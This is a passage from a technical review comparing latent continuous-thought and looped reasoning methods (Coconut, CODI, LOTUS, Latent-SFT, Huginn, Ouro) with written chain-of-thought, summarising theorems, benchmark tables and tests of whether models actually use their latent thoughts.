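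The latent model has to be larger to do this. It must hold eight partial sums at once in the first round, and its parameter count grows with the size of the whole calculation. The text model does one operation at a time, so its parameter count depends only on the hardest single operation. Xu and Sato also allow a different model for each input length, and their theorems are about what some choice of parameters could do, whether or not training would find those parameters. A company has to use one model of fixed width for everything. Once a problem has more parallel parts than that model can hold, the latent model's advantage should shrink.

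They prove that latent models can solve some problems that text models can't when the number of steps can grow only as a power of log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. For *n* = 1,000, log₂ *n* is about 10, so a budget of (log₂ *n*)² would be about 100 steps. The proof assumes that deeper circuits of a standard type can do more than shallower ones, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. If the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, text models can carry out any circuit whose size grows in the same way, though they may take longer than latent models, as in the bandwidth result.

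Xu and Sato tested this by training small looped and text models on four tasks that suit parallel computation. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 elements of a mathematical group | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
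| Edit distance between two strings | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

With eight times as many steps, the text models matched or beat the looped ones on every task except arithmetic. Each looped step takes more computation, because a looped model recomputes the whole sequence on every loop, while a text model reuses its stored vectors and computes only one new position. Xu and Sato argue that the delay per step is still comparable, because text generation is limited by how fast chips can read data from memory. Their argument supports latent reasoning's advantage in speed, but its advantage in total computation would be smaller.

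Text also has an advantage, because choosing a token can involve chance. Some quantities are very hard to calculate exactly but easy to estimate by random trials. For example, a model could estimate how many combinations of switch positions satisfy a complicated rule by trying random combinations and counting the ones that work. A text model can write down random choices and work through the consequences. In Xu and Sato's definition, a latent model reasons deterministically and makes random choices only when it outputs a token of its answer. They prove that text can therefore approximate some counts and probability distributions that latent reasoning cannot, even with many more steps.

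This result depends on another unproved assumption, that some of these problems can't be approximated efficiently without randomness. It also depends on defining latent reasoning as deterministic. A designer could feed random numbers into the hidden steps, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Exploration and exact calculation

Choosing a token also removes small errors. When a tape recording is copied repeatedly, the hiss from each copy carries over to the next. Writing out the words and reading them aloud removes the hiss, as long as every word is still audible. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) argue in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* that this difference makes text better at exact calculation and latent reasoning better at exploring alternatives.

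On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-2-sized models scored 42.9% when reasoning in text and 34.1% when using Coconut, a latent reasoning method. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, they scored 77.5% with text and 97.0% with Coconut. Coconut took far fewer steps on both, averaging 8.2 tokens or thoughts on GSM8K, compared with 25 for text.

For text, the theorem assumes that noise is too small to change which token is most likely, and concludes that such noise never changes the final answer. This follows almost directly from the assumption, since every token stays the same. The theorem doesn't establish how often real noise is large enough to change a token, after which the model builds on a definite mistake. It also assumes that later steps use only the tokens. A real transformer also reads its stored vectors, so some noise could survive there.

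For latent reasoning, they derive a formula for how errors add up. Each step adds random noise with an average squared size of *s*, and multiplies differences between vectors by *L*. After *M* steps, the expected squared error is

*s* × (1 − *L*²ᴹ) / (1 − *L*²).

| Multiplier *L* | Error after 6 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.6*s* | 2.8*s* |
| 1 (the formula's limit) | 6*s* | 100*s* |
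| 1.2 | 18*s* | about 10¹⁶*s* |

Long latent reasoning looks unworkable if each step magnifies differences, but if each step shrinks them, the error soon levels off and a hundred steps are hardly worse than six. Zou and colleagues define *L* as the most that a step can magnify a difference, so for a real network the formula is better read as an upper limit on the error. A model could also learn to correct its errors along the way, much as choosing a token corrects them.

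Adding noise to trained models left the accuracy of text reasoning flat up to a threshold, after which it fell sharply. Coconut's accuracy fell from the start, though less on ProsQA than on GSM8K, which fits the idea that slightly noisy vectors disrupt arithmetic but not search. The models had 124 million parameters and took six latent steps, so these results are weak evidence about how large models would handle hundreds of steps.

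The exploration half of the argument depends on how certain the model is of its next step. Zou and colleagues prove that greater certainty makes each step more robust to noise but moves the model further from exploring its options evenly. They measure certainty by the probability of the model's top choice. At 99%, noise has to shift the relative scores by at least 4.6 to change the choice, while at 60% a shift of 0.4 can be enough. But a model that is 99% sure of one option almost never tries the others.

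Zou and colleagues' conclusion that text explores badly assumes that the model is almost certain at every step. The entropy measurements contradict this, because the model is quite uncertain about a minority of tokens, including those where the reasoning branches. The theorem also applies to a single chain of thought, and they acknowledge that sampling several chains restores some exploration. A text model can also write "wait" and try something else.

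Their evidence that Coconut considers several paths at once is also inconclusive. When they turned its thoughts into token probabilities, the top token usually had between 20% and 50% on GSM8K and less than 60% on ProsQA. That might mean that a thought contains several paths, or that it doesn't correspond well to any token. Even with these low top probabilities on GSM8K, Coconut did not score close to the text model there.

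### What small models learn to keep

All these theorems concern what a model could compute, not what training teaches it. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) observes that existing analyses establish what latent thought can compute but show less about what makes a particular vector a good representation of a thought.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied the internal states of small models on a task with known intermediate results. The models were trained with CODI, a method that teaches a model to use six continuous thoughts to reproduce the internal state it would reach by writing out its reasoning. The task starts with a number from 0 to 49. At each step, the model multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. If the starting number is 7 and the inputs are 8 and 3, the first step gives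 57, which leaves a remainder of 7, and the second gives 22.

With two or three steps, Liang and Pan could find the intermediate results in the model's vectors. From four steps on, they could reliably find only the last one or two. The model performed worse when they replaced 50 with a prime number. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 50 leaves only five possible results, so much of what came before stops affecting the answer and the model can take shortcuts. With a prime, multiplying by anything except zero loses no information, and the answer still depends on every input.

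Failing to find a result in a vector does not prove that it is absent, and these models had only three layers. But a number from 0 to 49 takes 5.6 bits, which would easily fit in one token, and the models still did not learn to carry it reliably from one thought to the next.

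## Continuous thoughts against written reasoning: the experiments

AI 2027 cites Coconut, which researchers at Meta published in December 2024, as evidence that neuralese could work. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to replace written steps with continuous thoughts. GPT-2 was already tiny and old by then, but many later experiments reuse Coconut's training data and tests.

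### How Coconut learns, and how well it does

In one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A written solution might go 16 − 3 = 13, then 13 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. Coconut's training replaces these steps one at a time, each with two continuous thoughts.

| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer |
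|---|---|
| Initial | Step 1, step 2, step 3 |
| 1 | Two thoughts, step 2, step 3 |
| 2 | Four thoughts, step 3 |
| 3 | Six thoughts |

A last stage keeps the six thoughts and deletes whatever text remains in longer solutions.

At every stage, training corrects only the remaining text and the answer. Nothing specifies what a thought should contain, so the model can use it for anything that helps predict what comes next. Hao and colleagues point out that the model could learn to represent reasoning steps better than human language does. But it needs the written steps early in training. When they trained GPT-2 with six thoughts from the start, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than a model that answered without reasoning.

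The other main test, ProsQA, describes links between invented categories ("every zumpus is a jompus") and asks which of two categories a character belongs to. Theorists have proved that a vector could follow several paths at once in this kind of graph problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Coconut, written reasoning, and two variants that go through the same stages as Coconut but have no continuous thoughts.

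| How GPT-2 reasons | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| In writing | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Not at all | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with blank pause tokens for thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing for thoughts | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On GSM8K, continuous thoughts add at least 10 points to what staged training achieves without them, but Coconut still scores 8.8 points below written reasoning.

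Coconut's 19.5-point lead on ProsQA is weaker evidence for latent reasoning than it appears, because the gain comes mostly from withdrawing the written steps gradually. The two variants come within 1.5 points of Coconut without using any vectors. Another method, iCoT, deletes the written steps little by little until the model answers directly, and it scored 98.2%. The written baseline is also weak. It scored less than a point above a model that didn't reason at all, because its reasoning often included false links between categories or led to the wrong one. Hao and colleagues themselves conclude that the model's computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on such tasks.

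Hao and colleagues did find signs of a search. They could make Coconut switch back to text after any number of thoughts and measure how likely it was to name each category next. In one example, "lempus" was the most likely category after one thought, with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", with 0.87. "Rorpus" lies on a different branch, so Coconut could not have ruled out every branch but that of "lempus" after the first thought. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, in which a program examines every option at one depth before going deeper.

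### Using the written steps as a guide

Coconut doesn't constrain what its continuous thoughts contain, but most of its successors tie them more closely to written reasoning. *CODI* (2025) does this at a single point, just before the answer, by training the model's internal state to match the one it reaches when it writes out its reasoning. Training takes a single stage instead of a curriculum, so the model has no earlier stages to partly forget.

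*SIM-CoT* (2025) addresses an instability seen in its experiments, where without stronger guidance the thoughts lose their diversity and no longer encode distinct steps. To prevent this, it adds a second network during training that has to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought. The developers discard this network after training, so it hardly slows the model down.

Coconut and CODI normally use a fixed number of thoughts, however hard the problem. CoLaR instead trains the model to produce the average of the vectors for each group of consecutive tokens in a written solution, so longer solutions get more thoughts.

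On GPT-2, these methods roughly match written reasoning. *SIM-CoT* reports that its method beats written reasoning by 2.1%, although later comparisons found it level or slightly behind. The methods have more trouble matching written reasoning in larger models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) compared methods at three model sizes on GSM8K. All the models were trained on GSM8K-Aug, which has 385,000 problems with solutions written as short equations.

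| Model | Written | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 |

Both latent methods improve with size, but text improves faster, and even with SIM-CoT the gap grows from 0.1 points to 9.2. Coconut may get worse with size. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.1% for Coconut on GPT-2 and only 21.2% on the 1B Llama model. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.0% on the same Llama model, so the drop may be due more to how each group trained the model than to its size.

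These methods are also inefficient in the same way as text, because each thought has to wait for the one before it. PCCoT and KaVa instead start with rough versions of 24 thoughts and refine them all together in three rounds. PCCoT guides the thoughts with CODI's method, and KaVa guides them with a compressed copy of the cached vectors from a model that writes out its reasoning. According to Fan and colleagues, the gap with text still grew with model size. KaVa trailed text by 1.9 points on a smaller model and by 5.8 at 3B.

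### LOTUS

Fan and colleagues' own method, LOTUS, refines its thoughts in parallel and also gives each one a precise target. It works as follows:

1. After the question come 150 blank positions, in six blocks of 25.
2. The model processes all 150 together, feeds the resulting vectors back in, and does this for six loops.
3. In training, each position must then predict one token of the written solution. The first block covers the first step, the second block covers the second, and so on.
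4. The model must also produce the right answer from the vectors.

When LOTUS answers a new question, it goes straight from the last loop to the answer without turning these vectors into text. It would fail the prediction market's test for neuralese because the number of loops is fixed, but it does replace a written chain of thought with vectors.

Fan and colleagues ran LOTUS on two versions of the training data, one with solutions written as equations and one with solutions in full sentences. The figures below are for the 3B Llama model on GSM8K. The times cover only the thinking, for one question at a time on a single H100 chip.

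| Written solutions | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, LOTUS | Thinking time, text | Thinking time, LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 71.5% | 70.0% | 338.8 ms | 133.0 ms |
| Sentences | 68.41% | 68.13% | 963.6 ms | 140.8 ms |

The near-tie and the sevenfold speedup both come from the version with sentences, where the 0.28-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. In the version with equations, written reasoning leads by 1.5 points, or by 0.9 if LOTUS also uses CODI's training target. LOTUS's reasoning is 2.5 times faster there, or 2.1 times faster when the time to read the question and write the answer is included.

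The two rows also show that much of the sevenfold speedup is available without vectors. A text model that writes equations takes about a third as long as one that writes sentences, and it is more accurate. People can read equations, so the fair speed comparison on these problems is between LOTUS and the model that writes equations, and LOTUS is about two and a half times as fast.

Even this figure depends on the chip having only one question to work on. LOTUS performs 900 updates (150 positions in each of six loops) to replace a few dozen written tokens. It is still faster because text generation is limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic, and Fan and colleagues found that going from 6 positions to 300 added only 30 ms. In a busy data centre, other users' questions already fill the chip's spare capacity, so LOTUS's extra arithmetic would use capacity those questions need, and the speedup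 would probably shrink.

LOTUS also generalised well to three other sets of arithmetic problems, averaging 63.9% against 62.1% for text. Most of the lead comes from SVAMP, a set of short word problems, where LOTUS scored 75.7% and text 71.0%. On GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, text scored 17.0% and LOTUS 16.0%. That fits the argument that text is better at exact calculation, though a one-point difference is weak support.

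LOTUS comes close to the accuracy of written reasoning by using its vectors more or less as tokens, which bears on the bandwidth argument. Without the token-by-token targets, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. With one position per step instead of 25, it fell to 49.7%; with five, it was 67.5%. If a vector held a thousand tokens' worth of usable reasoning, one per step should have been enough. This isn't a clean test of what a vector can hold, because LOTUS trains each position to predict a single token, so a lone position has only the first token of its step as a target.

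People can also partly read these vectors, and much more easily than Agent-4's neuralese. When Fan and colleagues converted the final vectors into token probabilities, the most likely token matched the written solution 70.9% of the time, and the right token was among the top five 85.8% of the time. Some vectors also gave high probability to numbers from a different valid solution, which the model had never seen for that problem. About 64% of such numbers appeared among the top five tokens for at least one vector.

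LOTUS also can't simply reason for longer on hard problems, as a text model can by writing more. Running it for a seventh loop lowered its accuracy slightly, to 69.3%. Six blocks cover 99% of GSM8K solutions, and for anything longer the model has to write out the remaining steps.

### The claim that latent reasoning beats text at 7B

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on larger models and harder problems. It attributes Coconut's weakness to a mismatch between vectors. A model's first layers learn to process token embeddings, but Coconut feeds them vectors from the last layer, which are quite different. In the paper's method, Latent-SFT, every thought is a weighted mixture of token embeddings, much like the vectors passed between revisions in DiffusionGemma.

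An encoder determines what each mixture should contain by reading a written solution and compressing every few tokens into one thought. The thoughts must hold enough information for a model to reconstruct the rest of the solution and the answer. A language model then learns to produce these thoughts by itself. Deng and colleagues add random noise to the target thoughts so that the language model doesn't memorise them.

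Latent-SFT was tested on a 7B model that DeepSeek had made by training a Qwen model on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The tests were MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and AIME 2024, a hard exam for American high-school students.

| How the 7B model reasons | MATH-500 | Steps used | AIME 2024 | Steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | 73.8% | 2,766 | 17.7% | 4,016 |
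| Latent-SFT | 79.8% | 759 | 19.2% | 1,484 |
| Latent-SFT with raw last-layer vectors | 67.8% | 698 | 7.8% | 1,509 |

The result on MATH-500 is the best evidence so far that latent reasoning can be more accurate than text, but the conditions favoured latent reasoning. Deng and colleagues limited every chain to 4,000 tokens or thoughts "to ensure a fair comparison", and trained only on solutions shorter than that because they had limited computing power. Each thought stands for several tokens, so the limit hardly affected Latent-SFT. The written chains on AIME averaged about 4,000 tokens, which suggests that many hit the limit before reaching an answer. The experiment supports the claim that latent reasoning achieves more in a fixed number of steps, but it doesn't show which method would be more accurate if both could finish. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a lead of 1.5 points is less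 than half a problem.

The last row is relevant to neuralese because raw vectors, which are far less constrained than mixtures of token embeddings, did worse on both tests, by 12 points on MATH-500. Here too, the method that did well keeps its vectors close to words.

Latent-SFT's results on smaller models are less convincing. On GSM8K with the 1B Llama model, Deng and colleagues report 52.4% for Latent-SFT and 49.4% for text. But with the same model and training problems, Fan and colleagues got 58.4% from text, and Cui and colleagues got 61.7%. CODI scored 13.3% in Deng and colleagues' tests but more than 50% in the other two papers. Their training settings evidently did not suit every method, and a better-tuned text model would have beaten Latent-SFT easily. Their CoLaR results still show a consistent tradeoff, with accuracy falling from 40.1% when it merged two tokens into each thought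 to 26.8% when it merged five.

### Whether the thoughts do the work

A model that produces thoughts and gets the right answer may not have used them. Cui and colleagues tested for this by removing thoughts. They compared Coconut and CODI, whose training does little to specify what each thought should contain, with SIM-CoT and CoLaR, which give every thought a target. They call the first approach weak supervision and the second strong supervision.

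CODI on the 1B Llama model solved around 30% of GSM8K without any thoughts. On ProsQA, removing the thoughts made almost no difference to any method except CoLaR, which fell to about chance. Cui and colleagues then added random noise to a thought just before the model answered. The noise was about a hundred times as large as the thought vector, so little of the original could have survived. For comparison, they did the same to the last written token of a text model. Scores are for the 1B model.

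| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |

They call the accuracy that remains when the thoughts are ruined a "shortcut", meaning that the model gets from the question to the answer without using its thoughts. On ProsQA, this accounts for nearly all of Coconut's and CODI's accuracy. On GSM8K, the word is a little harsh, because some of the problems are easy enough to answer without reasoning. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a 1B model trained to answer without any reasoning scored 28.8%, about what CODI scores with its thoughts ruined. CODI's thoughts seem to account for the other half of its score.

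Removing thoughts can also understate their importance, because a model may have several ways of reaching the same answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* therefore added a test that corrupted the question but restored the thoughts from an uncorrupted run, to see whether they could bring back the right answer. On graph problems, the restored thoughts contributed almost nothing. On arithmetic, the full set of thoughts could outweigh the corrupted question for both Coconut and CODI.

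The thoughts also mattered in Liang and Pan's small CODI models, where accuracy on two-step problems fell to 3.8% when the model had to answer without access to the thoughts or the markers around them. But Liang and Pan could completely repair a corrupted run by restoring one vector at the marker that opens the thoughts, before the model had produced any. Restoring the later thoughts repaired nothing. The model had apparently done the first step while reading the question and used the early thoughts to store the result.

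*CALR* (October 2026) tested a system that learns its thoughts from images of written reasoning. Deleting the thoughts, or replacing them with random vectors, cut the system's accuracy from 43% to 1%. Accuracy was still 42% with thoughts taken from a different problem, and 43% with the same thoughts used for every problem. The system needed something resembling its usual thoughts in order to answer, but they didn't have to contain any reasoning about the problem.

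This makes Cui and colleagues' results harder to interpret. CoLaR's collapse under noise might mean, as they argue, that its thoughts contain real reasoning, or it might mean that CoLaR can't answer after an input so unlike its training. Exchanging thoughts between problems would be a better test. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports tests of this kind on four systems that use latent thoughts to answer questions about images. For each system, at least one uninformative replacement for the thoughts left accuracy roughly unchanged.

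The evidence that models use their continuous thoughts is therefore strongest for arithmetic, where latent methods usually do worse than written reasoning or about as well, and weakest for graph problems, where latent methods have their biggest lead.

### Breadth-first search and a hundred attempts

Cui and colleagues also tested whether Coconut searches in parallel. They first had to fix a problem: a fully trained Coconut model could no longer switch from thoughts back to text partway through a problem. Mixing examples from earlier training stages into later ones restored this ability. It also raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 41.1%, within 2.5 points of their text model. Most of Coconut's original deficit on this test therefore came from how it was trained.

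They then let the repaired model take one to five latent steps, made it finish in text, and sampled 100 random endings for each problem. A text model wrote the same number of steps without randomness before its endings began to vary. Pass@100 is the share of problems with at least one right answer among the 100. The majority vote takes the most common answer.

| Steps before the endings | Different answers, latent | Different answers, text | Pass@100, latent | Pass@100, text | Majority vote, latent | Majority vote, text |
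|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 9.3 | 82.3% | 62.2% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 75.7% | 48.3% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 69.1% | 44.1% | 39.4% | 43.6% |

A continuous thought leaves more possibilities open than a written step. But Coconut's candidates become fewer as it goes deeper, whereas breadth-first search would collect more. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model drops some paths before exploring them properly. It also makes poor use of those it keeps, since the right answer is often among the hundred but isn't the most common one.

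A lead of 20 points or more on Pass@100 would be valuable wherever a computer can easily check answers, as it can with code that has to pass a test. But the text model in this experiment had to begin all 100 attempts with identical steps. After five of them, most GSM8K problems are already solved or lost, so the rest of the attempt can change little. A text model would normally make random choices from its first word, which should give it a wider range of answers. A fair test of latent reasoning as a source of ideas would let the text model do this.

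According to Cui and colleagues, strong supervision makes shortcuts less common but leaves a model with fewer alternatives. On GPT-2, the repaired Coconut averaged 15.8 different answers per problem and CoLaR only 3.2. The pattern is less clear on the 1B model, where CoLaR averaged 7.6, slightly more than the 6.4 for CODI, a weakly supervised method.

### The gap by task and model size

For each comparison, the table gives the accuracy of written reasoning and of a leading latent method. A positive gap means the latent method did better.

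| Task | Model size | Written | Latent | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 124M | 42.9% | 34.1% (Coconut) | −8.8 | Hao and colleagues |
| GSM8K | 124M | 42.7% | 44.1% (LOTUS) | +1.4 | Fan and colleagues |
| GSM8K | 1B | 61.7% | 56.0% (SIM-CoT) | −5.7 | Cui and colleagues |
| GSM8K | 1B | 58.4% | 57.3% (LOTUS) | −1.1 | Fan and colleagues |
| GSM8K | 1B | 49.4% | 52.4% (Latent-SFT) | +3.0 | Deng and colleagues |
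| GSM8K | 3B | 71.5% | 70.0% (LOTUS) | −1.5 | Fan and colleagues |
| GSM8K | 3B | 61.1% | 62.4% (Latent-SFT) | +1.3 | Deng and colleagues |
| GSM8K, solutions in sentences | 3B | 68.4% | 68.1% (LOTUS) | −0.3 | Fan and colleagues |
| MATH-500, chains up to 4,000 steps | 7B | 73.8% | 79.8% (Latent-SFT) | +6.0 | Deng and colleagues |
| AIME 2024, chains up to 4,000 steps | 7B | 17.7% | 19.2% (Latent-SFT) | +1.5 | Deng and colleagues |
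| ProsQA | 124M | 77.5% | 97.0% (Coconut) | +19.5 | Hao and colleagues |
| ProsQA | 1B | 90.6% | 99.4% (Coconut) | +8.8 | Cui and colleagues |

Whether latent or written reasoning scores higher on GSM8K depends on who trained the text model. The three written-reasoning scores at 1B are for the same Llama model trained on the same problems, but they range from 49.4% to 61.7%. This 12-point spread is larger than any latent advantage in the table outside ProsQA. At 3B, Latent-SFT beats its own text baseline but scores 9 points below Fan and colleagues' text model.

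These models are also far smaller than those companies use for research, and most of the problems are very short. A GSM8K solution rarely needs more than six steps, so almost none of these experiments show whether vectors can carry a line of reasoning through hundreds of dependent steps. The 7B experiment comes closest, but its thoughts were mixtures of tokens. Later work in 2026 has done more to introduce new training methods than to increase scale. In a July paper by You and colleagues, the main tests used models of 124 million and 1 billion parameters.

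The largest omission in these comparisons is probably reinforcement learning, which companies now use to improve their text models by rewarding chains of thought that lead to correct answers. The text models in the table learned only by imitating worked solutions, although DeepSeek's 7B model had at least learned from a stronger reasoner. Latent models need a workaround to use reinforcement learning, because it makes successful choices more probable, and a vector that the network simply computes has no probability to raise.

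You et al. switch off random parts of the network to produce slightly different thoughts on each attempt. They then treat each thought as a draw from a bell curve and shift the centre of the curve towards thoughts that led to correct answers. The model also learns when to stop thinking. *Latent Thought Credit* (August 2026) instead samples several answers after each thought, so one lucky or unlucky answer doesn't decide whether the thought counts as good.

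The method of You et al. raised the share of GSM8K problems that a 1B CODI model could solve at least once in 16 attempts from 67.5% to 70.3%. Its accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, from 55.22% to 55.27%. They also report that the improved model scores 1.17 points higher on GSM8K than a model that reasons in text, with 75% fewer steps. But the text model was trained only on worked solutions, while the latent model was also trained with reinforcement learning.

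## Looped models: more internal computation before each word

In LOTUS, Fan and colleagues used loops to replace a written chain of thought. A looped model can also keep the written chain and do more computation before each word. Such a model might recover some of the benefit of latent reasoning without reasoning for thousands of steps in a form people can't read.

### How the loop works

Huginn is an early example at a reasonable scale. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe its eight layers, which do three jobs:

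1. Two entry layers turn the text into vectors, *e*.
2. A block of four layers starts from random numbers, *s*₀, and computes *s*₁ = *R*(*e*, *s*₀), then *s*₂ = *R*(*e*, *s*₁), and so on.
3. After *r* loops, two exit layers turn *s*ᵣ into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. The block takes *e* as input again on every loop to keep the process stable. In training, the number varied at random around an average of 32 so that users could choose the number of loops later.

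Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, runs its whole stack of layers four times. It also has a learned rule for stopping early, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, call an exit gate. After each loop, the gate produces a probability λ of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by loop *n* is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ),

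and the model stops once this passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the running total is 0.20, then 0.60, then 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 0.8 after three. The gate learns from how much each extra loop improved the model's prediction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Ouro 1.4B scored about 66% when it stopped after 2.5 loops on average, compared with 67.35% for all four.

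A looped transformer can still train on every position of a text at once, which is one of the transformer's main advantages. Loop 2 at the tenth token uses the result of loop 1 at that token and, through attention, the loop 2 states of earlier tokens. It never needs a later loop from an earlier token, so the computer can finish loop 1 for the whole text, then loop 2, and so on. Four loops take four passes, whether the text has 100 tokens or 4,000. If the model instead fed its final vector from each token into the next, it would have to finish each token before starting the next, and 4,000 tokens would take 4,000 passes in sequence.

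After its last loop, a looped model chooses an ordinary token, so it can write out its reasoning as any other model can.

### Huginn and Ouro

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Layers | Loops | Layer steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 8 | 32 on average | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 7.7 trillion | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 7.7 trillion | 48 | 4 | 192 |

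Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn keeps improving on reasoning benchmarks "up to a computation load equivalent to 50 billion parameters". This figure measures the computation needed to run Huginn. The looped block has 1.5 billion parameters, so running it 32 times takes as much computation as 48 billion parameters would, and the rest of the model adds about 2 billion. Huginn is not as good as a 50-billion-parameter model, and in earlier tests it did far worse than written reasoning on grade-school arithmetic.

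Ouro is the stronger evidence for looping. Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared it with ordinary models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 series, before any of the models were tuned to follow instructions. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
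| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Ouro does about as well as models with three times its parameters, but it runs its parameters four times per token. Ouro 1.4B does about as much computation per token as an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model, and Ouro 2.6B about as much as a 10-billion-parameter one. Looping therefore saves memory here, but Ouro uses slightly more computation per token than the Qwen3 model it matches.

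Much of the large lead on MATH-500 probably comes from training data. Ouro's last stage of pretraining included many worked solutions, and ordinary models also vary widely on this test. For example, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 68.6%, beating a Qwen3 model twice its size. By a rough count, Ouro 1.4B also used about 40% as much training computation as Qwen3 4B, but more than three times as much as Gemma 3 4B. We therefore can't tell from comparisons between different companies' models how much of the difference comes from the loops.

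### Gains at equal parameters and at equal compute

In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained looped and ordinary models on the same data. At 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model scored 28.4 on Core, a collection of language benchmarks, and the ordinary model scored 25.5. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1, nearly as much as the ordinary model with 1.3 billion. But it ran the middle third of its layers eight times, which multiplies the work in its layers by about 3.3 (1/3 + 8/3 + 1/3). It therefore did roughly twice as much computation per token as the larger ordinary model.

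They also held both parameters and training compute fixed, so each extra loop meant training on less text. At the smallest compute budget, a 140-million-parameter model scored 7.6 with loops and 7.9 without. At a budget 64 times as large, it scored 16.2 with loops and 15.0 without. The best number of loops rose from two to ten over the same range. Loops probably become the better use of compute because a small model that has already trained on a lot of text gains little from more.

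A company that isn't short of memory has another option, which is to spend the computation on a larger ordinary model. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tested this in 116 training runs. Every model did 20 layers' worth of computation per token. The ordinary ones had 20 different layers. The looped ones had two entry layers, two exit layers and a block that accounted for the other 16, such as four layers run four times. The results fit a formula for the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

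loss = *E* + *A*(*N*ₒₙ꜀ₑ + *r*^φ *N*ₗₒₒₚ)^−α + *B D*^−β

Here *N*ₒₙ꜀ₑ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, *N*ₗₒₒₚ is the number in the looped block, *r* is the number of loops and *D* is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and the important one is φ. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra runs would add nothing.

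They measured φ at 0.46. Four loops of a block are equivalent to 4^0.46 = 1.9 different blocks, and eight loops to 2.6. In their example, a 410-million-parameter model with four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with 1 billion. The disadvantage persisted in a test with about 20 times the computation of their largest main runs.

φ depends on the model's design and training. Developers often save computation by sending training corrections back through only the last few loops, as Geiping and colleagues did with Huginn. This shortcut lowered φ to 0.38. φ rose to 0.65 when the model passed two parallel streams of information between loops instead of one, which would make four loops worth about 2.5 blocks. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) applies the same kind of law to models that use only some of their parameters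 on each token.

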